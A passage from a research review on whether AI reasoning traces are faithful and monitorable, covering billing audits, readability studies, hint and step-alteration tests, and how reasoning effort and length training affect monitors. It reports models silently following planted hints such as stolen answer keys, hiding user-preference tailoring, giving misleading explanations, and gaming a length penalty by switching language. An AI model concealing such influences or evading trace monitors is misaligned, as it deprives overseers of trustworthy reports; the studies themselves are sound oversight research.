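Even a successful audit reveals some of the reasoning. With 256-token blocks, an honest provider exposes on average 38% of its blocks, and so about 4% of its tokens. Sun and colleagues had a language model try to reconstruct 100 maths samples from this kind of material. The reconstructions shared little wording with the originals but seemed to preserve the core meaning. They might interest a competitor, since Bhambri and colleagues found summaries useful for training.

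The largest obstacle is that CoIn relies on the provider to compute the embeddings, build the tree, answer the auditor's queries and open its traces if it fails the audit. A provider that wanted to overcharge could refuse. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds a similar weakness in 20 proposed ways of governing AI at the point of use, which are ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users aren't highly capable attackers. CoIn would be more useful if large customers or regulators required it, or if an honest provider used it to support its bills.

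#### Estimating the length from outside

A customer can roughly check the billed token count by timing the response, without the provider's cooperation. If a model writes about 60 tokens per second and takes 55 seconds, it should have produced about 3,300 tokens, so a bill for 12,000 would look suspicious.

However, the speed depends on how busy the provider's hardware is, and some of the wait may be time in a queue. Pro modes and subagents can also run several traces at once, which produces more tokens than the elapsed time suggests. Outside auditors can also predict the length from the question and answer, using open-weight models whose traces are visible. But a different model may reason for much longer on the same question, and even one model's traces vary a lot in length.

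Outside estimates are therefore better at detecting a large, consistent overcharge across thousands of requests than at proving that one bill is wrong. CoIn can check an individual response, and its hashes tie the bill to particular tokens, which timing can't do. But CoIn requires the provider's cooperation, while customers can time any provider's responses.

### Whether people understand a trace they can read

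Felder and colleagues tested whether a visual display makes traces easier to follow. Their system, ReTrace, uses a language model to sort a trace into phases, such as defining the problem or checking the answer, and to summarize each one. Readers can click a summary to see the original text. One version shows the phases as large blocks and the other along a timeline.

The study had 18 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, and 11 of them were from computer science or engineering. Each person examined three DeepSeek-R1 traces, from an arithmetic problem, a reading question and a logic puzzle. They saw one as plain text, one as blocks and one as a timeline, in varying orders, and answered nine questions about each.

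| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries (0–2, median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Ease of the task (1–7, median) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
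| Workload (0–100, median; lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the visual displays, and one compared the plain text to "a book without chapters". Workload was significantly lower with blocks than with plain text, and the timeline was significantly easier to use. Neither display made people significantly faster.

The evidence that the displays improve understanding is weaker than it looks. Participants estimated the share of checking much better with the displays because the displays show that share directly. The timeline was worse than plain text for finding the point of confidence. The displays also didn't help people judge whether the answer was right, probably because the questions were so easy that almost everyone could do so without them. A test with long traces and subtle errors would better show whether such displays help an auditor.

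Bhambri and colleagues asked a different question, which is whether the traces that are best for training models are also the easiest for people to read. They used questions about which events overlapped in time, and compared four kinds of text:

- DeepSeek-R1's raw traces
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words
- explanations that a language model wrote afterwards, with the answer already known
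- short, correct solutions that a program built from the relevant facts

They then ran four user studies with 25 people each. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 125 people, but the description of the studies gives 100.) Each group saw five examples of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5. The raw traces, which had worked best for training three of the four models, got the lowest ratings for clarity. Readers gave them 3.46 for how well they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's solutions. The raw traces also scored highest for mental demand, at 4.65, compared with 2.87 for the summaries.

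These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, since nobody tested them on the content. One result suggests that this feeling is unreliable. Readers gave the summaries 4.54 and the raw traces 3.33 when asked whether the reasoning was free of major gaps, even though the summaries were shortened versions of those traces. Each group saw only one kind of text, so people reading a summary couldn't see what was missing.

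Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and produce separate explanations for users. That may suit someone who wants help with a history question, but it would be a bad rule for auditing, because an explanation written afterwards can be clear and convincing without matching anything in the trace. A display like ReTrace's, which links an overview to the full text, would serve an auditor better. Felder and colleagues could build ReTrace only because DeepSeek-R1's traces are public. Even a reader who understands every line of a trace cannot assume that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

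## Whether the written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

Researchers call a reasoning trace "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They test for this in several ways, and a trace can pass one test and fail another.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The reasoning is correct | Check each step |
| The reasoning causes the answer | Change or remove part of the trace and see whether the answer changes |
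| The reasoning helps an observer predict the model | Show an observer the reasoning and see whether they predict the model's other answers better |

In the earlier trace for 23 × 47 − 19 × 31, every line could be correct even if the model would have answered 492 without writing any of them. A line could also be wrong and lead the model to a wrong answer, in which case the trace is incorrect but does cause the answer. Predicting the model's other answers from its trace matters more for judgments than for arithmetic. A model might list accurate facts about a patient and still leave a doctor unable to predict what it would conclude about a slightly older one.

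Even when a model's written steps are correct, they are weak evidence of how it reached its answer. A correct answer is also weak evidence that the steps are correct. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which more than half of the correct answers on complex tasks came with significant errors in the reasoning. This is unsurprising, since training usually rewards the answer and not the steps.

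### Altering a step and making the model continue

To test whether the trace causes the answer, a researcher can plant an error in it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, change one step, delete everything after it and make the model continue from there. If "23 × 47 = 1081" became "23 × 47 = 1181", the model could do one of three things:

- **Error propagation:** it uses the wrong number and answers 1181 − 589 = 592.
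- **Self-correction:** it points out the mistake and answers 492.
- **Silent bypass:** it answers 492 without mentioning the mistake.

The experiment used only questions that the model had first answered correctly in at least three steps. Jia and Mu altered a step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they changed a number or an operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted misleading text, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was right. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

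| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

When no steps were altered, Gemma correctly answered 86.5% of GSM8K questions, 74.8% of MMLU questions and 57.9% of BBH questions. So the harder the task was for Gemma, the more often an altered step led to a wrong answer. The same trend appeared within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of alteration did not vary. Across its subjects, error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

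Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning has little effect on the answer in easy tasks, but that the answer starts to depend on it in hard ones. Another explanation fits some of the data equally well. Questions about global facts mostly test recall, so they involve little reasoning. When a model's recall of a fact is weak, a confident false statement about it may be enough to change the answer. In that case, the test measures how suggestible the model is, which may differ from how much it relies on reasoning it wrote itself.

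The BBH figure is also probably too high. When two people checked a random sample of the results, they found error propagation in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% by the study's own labels. The tasks still ranked in the same order, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The distinction between self-correction and silent bypass is much less certain than the rate of wrong answers. The share of tested continuations labelled as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that labelled them.

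### Separating difficulty from the type of alteration

GSM8K was both the easiest task and the only one with altered numbers, so its low rate could have come from either. Jia and Mu therefore inserted misleading text into GSM8K solutions and altered numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BBH. With the earlier results, this gives a matched comparison for Gemma-2-9B:

| | GSM8K (easy) | BBH multistep arithmetic (hard) |
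|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of alteration had little effect on GSM8K, so altered numbers don't explain its low rate. Both did more damage on the hard task. The size of the error made almost no difference, since adding 1 to the number led to wrong answers about as often as doubling it.

Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to all 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the model explained, and the type of alteration for 0.8%. These figures understate how much the type matters. On hard arithmetic, altered numbers led to wrong answers 46 percentage points more often than misleading text did, while greater difficulty raised the rate for misleading text by 12 points. The overall figures don't show this because most of the continuations came from other tasks.

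An alteration seems to matter when it damages something the rest of the solution needs. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in only 18.9% of cases on a BBH task about true-or-false expressions and 16.2% on one about counting objects, where the numbers were often irrelevant.

These results may not carry over to current reasoning models. All three models are old and small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and only the DeepSeek model had learned to write long reasoning traces. For that model, Jia and Mu altered the solution it wrote after its trace, not the trace. If the model could still read its intact trace, it could easily recover, which might explain its low rates.

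A trace may be accurate even when there is a silent bypass, because the model may have worked out the answer internally and then described its method correctly. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test covers only the link from the text to the answer, not whether the text describes the model's internal computation.

### How much the later steps matter

Altering a step had less effect the later the step came. Across all tasks, the final answer was wrong after 33.5% of alterations made a quarter of the way through the reasoning, 27.4% of those made halfway through and 22.5% of those made three quarters of the way through. One reason is that fewer steps remain to build on a late error.

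In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model settles on its answer. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its answer and confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

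The boundary came near the middle of the trace on average, but its position varied widely between models. A version of Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Much of the text after the boundary reads like deliberation, with hedging and rechecking, but it rarely changed the answer. Scalena and colleagues call this text "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

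To test this further, they altered numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison isn't quite even. When the altered numbers came before the boundary, the trace stopped there and the model had to answer immediately. When they came after it, the model still had all of its earlier reasoning. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the later text does have some effect, which may be partly because it often restates the answer.

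Late checking can also be worthwhile even if it seldom changes the answer, because nobody knows beforehand which traces contain an error. In Wang and Reid's matched pairs, checking distinguished the longer answers that won from those that lost, which is a reason not to dismiss it.

The claim that a fixed final portion of the trace is useless has weaker support. Ye and colleagues report a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the trace, after which steps add little. But they define the horizon as the step whose corruption does the most damage, so corrupting any later step does less damage by definition. Their published horizons for three small models on three tasks range from 63% to 100% of the trace, and only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%. On one logic task, two of the models reached their horizon at the last step.

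#### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the larger models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They tried to predict each model's final answer partway through its trace in three ways: applying a small classifier to the model's internal activations, prompting the model to answer early, and having another language model judge whether the text so far pointed to an answer.

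On MMLU, the first two methods often identified DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start, well before the text revealed it. The model continued to write as if the question were open. On the harder GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the classifier improved than the text reader. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions.

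This agrees with the altered-step results, since both suggest that the answer depends more on the trace when the model finds the question hard. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty, but they had left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where the trace is least likely to affect the answer.

The two studies seem to disagree about rechecking. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realizations almost only in responses where the classifier's prediction shifted a lot, which suggests such language reflects real uncertainty. However, the results were inconsistent on whether the shift came at the same step as the language. A model could therefore change its answer early in a trace and still add several rechecks at the end that have no effect on the answer.

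### Whether a reader can tell which steps matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step without altering anything. They had the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original trace:

$$\text{effect of a step} = \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{trace including the step}) - \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{trace before the step})$$

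In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences asking whether it had made a mistake, and they look almost equally important. The first time, it considered the setup of the problem, and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second time, it considered the coordinates of one point and found a sign error, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Steps with a clear effect, meaning a change of more than 10 percentage points, made up about 2% of those written by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, and an even smaller share with it on. A step without a clear effect can still be necessary. If all 50 continuations would go on to calculate 23 × 47 = 1081 anyway, writing that line has no measured effect, although the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues make the same point about logic problems. Their measure finds turning points, which a routine calculation may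 not have.

They then asked language models to find these turning points by reading the trace. The best of them did better than chance, but scored about nine times lower than the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Training a model specifically for the task helped mostly with wrong answers:

| Answer at the end of the trace | Picks that really were turning points | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|
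| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

(The picks are the 0.5% of steps that each trained model ranked highest, on new questions from the benchmarks used in training.)

Turning points may be easier to find in wrong answers because the model often produces the wrong answer abruptly at the end. The text of correct answers seems to contain little sign of which steps were decisive. Du and colleagues tested only generated text from small Qwen3 models, and human experts might do better than their automated readers. Still, the result casts doubt on claims that a particular step in a clear trace is where the model "realized" something.

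### Predicting what the model will do

A reader may not need to know which step caused an answer if the explanation shows how the model will treat similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well explanations do this with Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), where "simulatability" is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour.

Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer sees the patient's details, the model's answer, and a second patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The observer predicts the model's answer for the second patient, first without the explanation and then with it. Over many such pairs, the score is

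$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, then

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{0.86 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = \frac{0.06}{0.20} = 0.30$$

The explanations removed a net 30% of the observer's errors. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 65% gives the same score, because it also removes 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations make predictions worse.

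Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers. Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, with NSG between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%.

#### What the gain comes from

A positive NSG score doesn't show that an explanation describes what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five families, a model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements.

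Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage was consistent, but an outsider's explanation still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain seems to come from having any sensible account of why someone might give that answer. Such an account can help partly by stopping observers from expecting the answer to change too often. When the model's answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a different one in 35% of cases without explanations and 18% with them.

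The score also depends on which observer makes the predictions. Based on the published averages, NSG is about 34% with Qwen3-32B as the observer and 23% with Gemini 3 Flash, which predicted better before seeing the explanations. A human expert might gain more or less than either, so NSG is more useful for comparing explanations under the same conditions than for measuring a fixed property of a model.

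#### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met that definition. This may overcount somewhat, since some of those observers could have been wrong without the explanation too.

In one example that is hard to excuse, though, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men again, although that principle implied going straight.

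Explanations were least useful on these moral dilemmas, where average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For one Gemma 3 model, NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have done better without its explanations. An average across subjects can therefore be high even when explanations make observers do worse on one of them.

#### Explanations and traces

The main results concern explanations written for the user, not reasoning traces. As a check, Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with the full traces of the Qwen 3 models. The traces also helped observers, but for every model in the family they helped less than the explanations did.

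One likely reason for this result is length, since the traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. The model was also prompted to explain its decision, but not to make its trace informative. A trace may be the more direct record and contain the deciding factor, but still be a poor guide if the reader has to find that factor among many others. Users without access to the trace may therefore lose less than they expect when predicting ordinary behaviour. The check covered only one family of open-weight models, and it doesn't show whether explanations would do as well when a model has a reason to conceal something.

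NSG has been tested mainly on choices between two options in tidy tables of facts. Mayne and colleagues warn that NSG is an average, so it can't guarantee reliable explanations where a single failure would be serious.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also test whether the trace omits something that influenced the answer. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

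*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Others presented the answer as coming from the grading system or a stolen answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases.

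According to Claude Sonnet 4, which judged the traces, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
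| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% |

Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking, but that it is harder for them to acknowledge deferring to an expert or an earlier answer. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

#### Disagreement over what counts

A second method for judging the same traces gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6%. It first searched for phrases such as "professor said" and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. For the professor hint, its rate was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% for Sonnet. The difference probably comes from traces that mention the professor but give other reasons for the answer. The phrase search counts any mention, whereas Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

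In the published figures, the ranking of models differs between the two methods, although Young reports that it is stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by one method and seventh by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think comes ninth by the first and third by the second. Neither list alone is a sound basis for a buyer to choose between models.

Also, even when a model mentions a hint, the rest of its reasoning may not have affected its answer. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model 100 stories about people's conduct and measured whether any step in its trace affected its verdict. Without a hint, 58% of the responses had at least one such step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. The verdict was mostly settled before the trace began, whether or not the trace mentioned the suggestion.

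#### The trace and the answer

Young also compared the traces with the answers that users would see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as models suppressing what they know. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, so many answers may have included little reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the answer would miss most of these influences.

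This is compatible with the finding that user-facing explanations predict behaviour better than traces. Mayne and colleagues asked for an explanation and measured how well it predicted behaviour in ordinary cases, while Young asked for a choice and looked for one unusual influence.

#### What hint tests leave out

The result also depends on which cases the test counts. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports that 11 models mentioned hints only 20.7% of the time without being asked to. That figure includes every question with a hint, even those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and so didn't need to mention it to explain the answer. Across all of the main experiment's prompts, models mentioned the hint in 899 of the 1,281 cases where they followed it, or about 70%, although a third of the prompts told them to look for hints. When Mehta gave that instruction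 with questions that contained no hint, models falsely reported one 68.2% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests reveal failures without measuring how useful explanations are. A model could fail to mention a planted hint and still give explanations that help people predict its ordinary decisions. They also argue that the tests will stop working as models improve, because testers have nothing to examine when a model resists the hint. That hasn't happened yet for open-weight models. The 12 that Young tested switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of cases, depending on the model.

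Young cites another objection, by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to notice a real argument for an option, and the model might then report that argument accurately in its trace. A test that checks only whether the trace mentions the hint would count it as unfaithful.

These objections limit what a hint test can show about a model's explanations in general, but the test is still useful for finding particular omissions. The datasets behind NSG contain no planted hints, so a model could score well on them and still fail to mention a stolen answer key every time it used one. For an auditor looking for that kind of influence, the omission rate matters more than the average gain in prediction.

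## How the reasoning setting changes what the written reasoning reveals

A model's trace can be short because someone chose a low setting or because the developer trained the model to be concise. A user can raise the setting without changing the model. Training for concision does change the model, so it can alter the answers as well as the trace, and the user may be unable to get the longer traces back.

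The reasoning setting and length training overlap in commercial products, since developers can use length penalties to teach a model its low setting. Experiments can separate them by running one model at several settings or by comparing a model before and after length training.

### One model at several settings

Mayne and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at four reasoning levels, from none to high effort. They measured how much each model's explanations helped observers predict that model's other answers (the NSG score). Claude's explanations helped slightly more at high effort than with no reasoning. GPT-5.2's showed no trend beyond the margin of error.

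The gain for Claude was small. In a related comparison, limited to questions where the two models gave the same answer, Claude's NSG was 33.9% without reasoning, 37.8% at low effort and 39.8% at high effort. Most of that rise came from turning reasoning on.

These scores rate the explanation in the answer, not the hidden trace. A model could write a much more candid trace at high effort and still give the user much the same explanation.

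Open-weight models allow a more direct test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduced FACE-Eval, which asks models for a view on contested questions, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle refugees. The model also sees evidence of the user's preference, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a tool. The evidence may be a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference. Another language model then judges whether the answer follows the preference and whether the trace states a decision to tailor the answer to it.

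When the user's message summarized their preference, gpt-oss-120b stated in its trace that it had decided to follow the preference in 15% of the answers that did so at low effort, 60% at medium and 82% at high. Higher effort made the model more likely to record the user's influence in its trace, but hardly changed how often it followed the preference.

The study's main measure is unstated tailoring, the share of all answers that follow the preference without a statement in the trace:

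$$\text{unstated} = \text{followed} \times (1 - \text{stated})$$

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those have a trace that doesn't mention doing so, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The table shows how the rate changed with effort for each of the four combinations of where the evidence appeared and how plain it was.

| Model | Settings compared | Unstated tailoring at higher effort |
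|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | low, medium, high | Fell in all four conditions |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | high, max | Fell mainly when the evidence was in the user's message |
| Inkling | 0.70, 0.99 | Fell clearly in one condition |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high, max | No clear change |
| GLM-5.2 | high, max | No test, because trace length stayed about the same |

The flat results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling are weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because both settings were near the top of each model's scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average trace grew by at most 1.5 times and Inkling's by 2.7 times, compared with about six times for gpt-oss-120b between medium and high. Some of the rise in the gpt-oss results may come from stock phrases rather than a fuller record, because a longer trace gives the judge more text in which to find a statement.

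Changing the thinking setting may not change the length of the reasoning trace, as with GLM-5.2. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive bias at different thinking budgets, therefore relies on the number of tokens each model used rather than the budget requested.

### Missing traces and misleading traces

At a low setting there may be no trace to read. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on 31,372 questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Each question involves people from different social groups, and "unknown" is always one of the options. The average trace was 24 tokens long at low effort and 86 at medium. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half of the answers came with no trace.

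The share of traces that acknowledged possible bias rose from 1.5% at low effort to 7.1% at medium effort. A typical acknowledgement, "I should be careful not to assume based on stereotypes," is a note of caution rather than an admission that the answer is biased. The automated judge agreed only moderately with human readers about when these acknowledgements occurred.

Blank traces could explain much of this rise. If the 1.5% covers all answers and half of the traces were blank, the rate among non-blank traces would be 3%. If four fifths were blank, it would be 7.5%, slightly above the rate at medium effort. Stereotyped answers were also more common at low effort, where the traces gave readers the least evidence.

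A trace can also mislead readers about what would change the model's answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two patients from a diabetes dataset who differ only in their genetic risk. Olmo3-7B predicted no diabetes for the patient with low genetic risk, and its trace included genetic risk but set it aside in favor of blood glucose as the main factor. The model predicted diabetes for the patient with medium genetic risk. All three observers who had read the first trace expected the answer to stay the same, while all three who hadn't read it correctly expected it to change.

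A reader can tell from the token count that a trace is missing, and can often fix this by raising the reasoning setting or checking the answer another way. The diabetes trace contains no sign that anything is wrong, and a longer version might only be more persuasive.

A monitoring system can miss improper influence if it treats a blank trace as a clean one. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at low effort, 600 of them without a trace, and an improper hint influences 5% of the answers in each group. That makes 30 influenced answers without a trace and 20 with one. If a monitor catches 15 of those 20, its success rate is 75% on the traces it read but only 30% overall. Reporting only the 75% would greatly overstate the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches.

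### What summaries show at low and high effort

Customers of hosted models usually see at most a summary of the model's reasoning. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 academic papers, at both low and high effort. They then searched bibliographic databases for every reference.

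| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| References matched to a real publication | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Median length of summary | 74 words | 248 words |
| Responses without a summary | 138 | 101 |

The high-effort summaries described more caution and more checking of authors, titles and dates than the low-effort ones. They were also longer, but length alone doesn't explain the difference. Among summaries of 51 to 100 tokens, 53% described caution at high effort, compared with 19% at low effort.

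Within each effort level, reference lists whose summaries described more checking were not consistently more accurate. GPT-5.5 had no search tools in this experiment, so any checking could only rely on its own memory. The summaries differ between the two effort levels, but they don't help a reader identify the reliable answers at either level.

About a tenth of the high-effort responses still had no summary. Mobini and colleagues gave these the lowest score for every kind of checking, but noted that a missing summary doesn't show that the model did no checking.

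### Training a model to be concise

The main evidence on concise training comes from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who applied ThinkPrune, the group-relative penalty and L1 to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They tested each L1 model with requests for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Counting each L1 length separately, there are five shortened conditions per base model, or 15 total. The table shows how much the traces helped observers predict the models' answers on seven prediction and decision tasks.

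| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group-relative penalty | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 conditions. But ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% without a measurable loss, and the group-relative penalty shortened them by 65% while NSG rose. Evidently, a good part of those original traces didn't help an observer.

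#### Less consistent answers

Most of the losses came more from inconsistent answers than from the traces. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 60% of the time, no explanation can help an observer predict its answer more than 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. Changes in this consistency correlated strongly with changes in NSG (0.87), while changes in trace length correlated much less strongly (0.46).

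Olmo3-7B's diabetes predictions show how this happens. Before length training, the model predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, when asked for 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. NSG on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The traces still emphasized glucose, but the answers no longer followed it reliably.

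Lower consistency explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 conditions, by the study's estimate. It explains only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with L1 requests of 512 and 1,000 tokens, so those traces probably did become less informative. The traces also became less useful to observers for recognizing when a small change in the question would change the answer. Even before training, they lowered observers' accuracy in such cases by 2 to 3 percentage points, and after training they lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 conditions.

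The L1 results may partly reflect length training that went badly. Olmo3-7B's score on MATH-500 fell from 92% to between 67% and 71%, depending on the request, so the training damaged its maths as well as its explanations. Bad training can't fully explain the results, though, because the group-relative penalty lowered Qwen3-4B's NSG by nearly 10 points without reducing its maths score.

#### Detecting an outside influence

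A trace can be a poor guide to a model's ordinary decisions and still reveal that something improper affected one of them. To test this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted cues in the questions and had DeepSeek V4 Flash read only the traces and judge whether the cue had influenced the answer. The monitor's score combines how many influenced answers it catches with how many others it correctly leaves alone:

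$$\text{score} = \text{catch rate} \times \sqrt{\text{clear rate without cue} \times \text{clear rate with cue}}$$

The catch rate needs an adjustment because a model might have given the cued answer without the cue. Suppose it chooses option A 10% of the time without a cue and 40% of the time with one. The cue then accounts for at least 30 of every 40 A answers given with the cue, or 75%. If the monitor flags 60% of those A answers, its adjusted catch rate is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. With clear rates of 0.9, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

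On FACE-Eval, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its base model, even with traces up to 70% shorter. Acknowledging an influence takes only a sentence, and short traces often began with one about the user's views, such as "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects".

The second test used 150 medical exam questions, with an added sentence claiming that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer or that doctors most often made that diagnosis. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models. With L1 requests of 512 tokens, however, scores fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

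The heavily shortened traces failed in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among its responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that 40% of traces ignored the cue, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. A keyword search would find the cue in Qwen3-4B's traces but miss the problem.

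The score also doesn't measure how often a cue succeeds. The claim about common diagnoses raised Olmo3-7B's chance of choosing the wrong answer by 25 percentage points before training with the group-relative penalty and by 39 points afterward. A developer who checked only whether the cue's influence was detectable could miss that the model had become easier to mislead.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite mixed results from other studies of length penalties. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that such penalties would make traces harder to monitor and confirmed this on toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, although their models learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese.

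### Whether longer reasoning is more transparent

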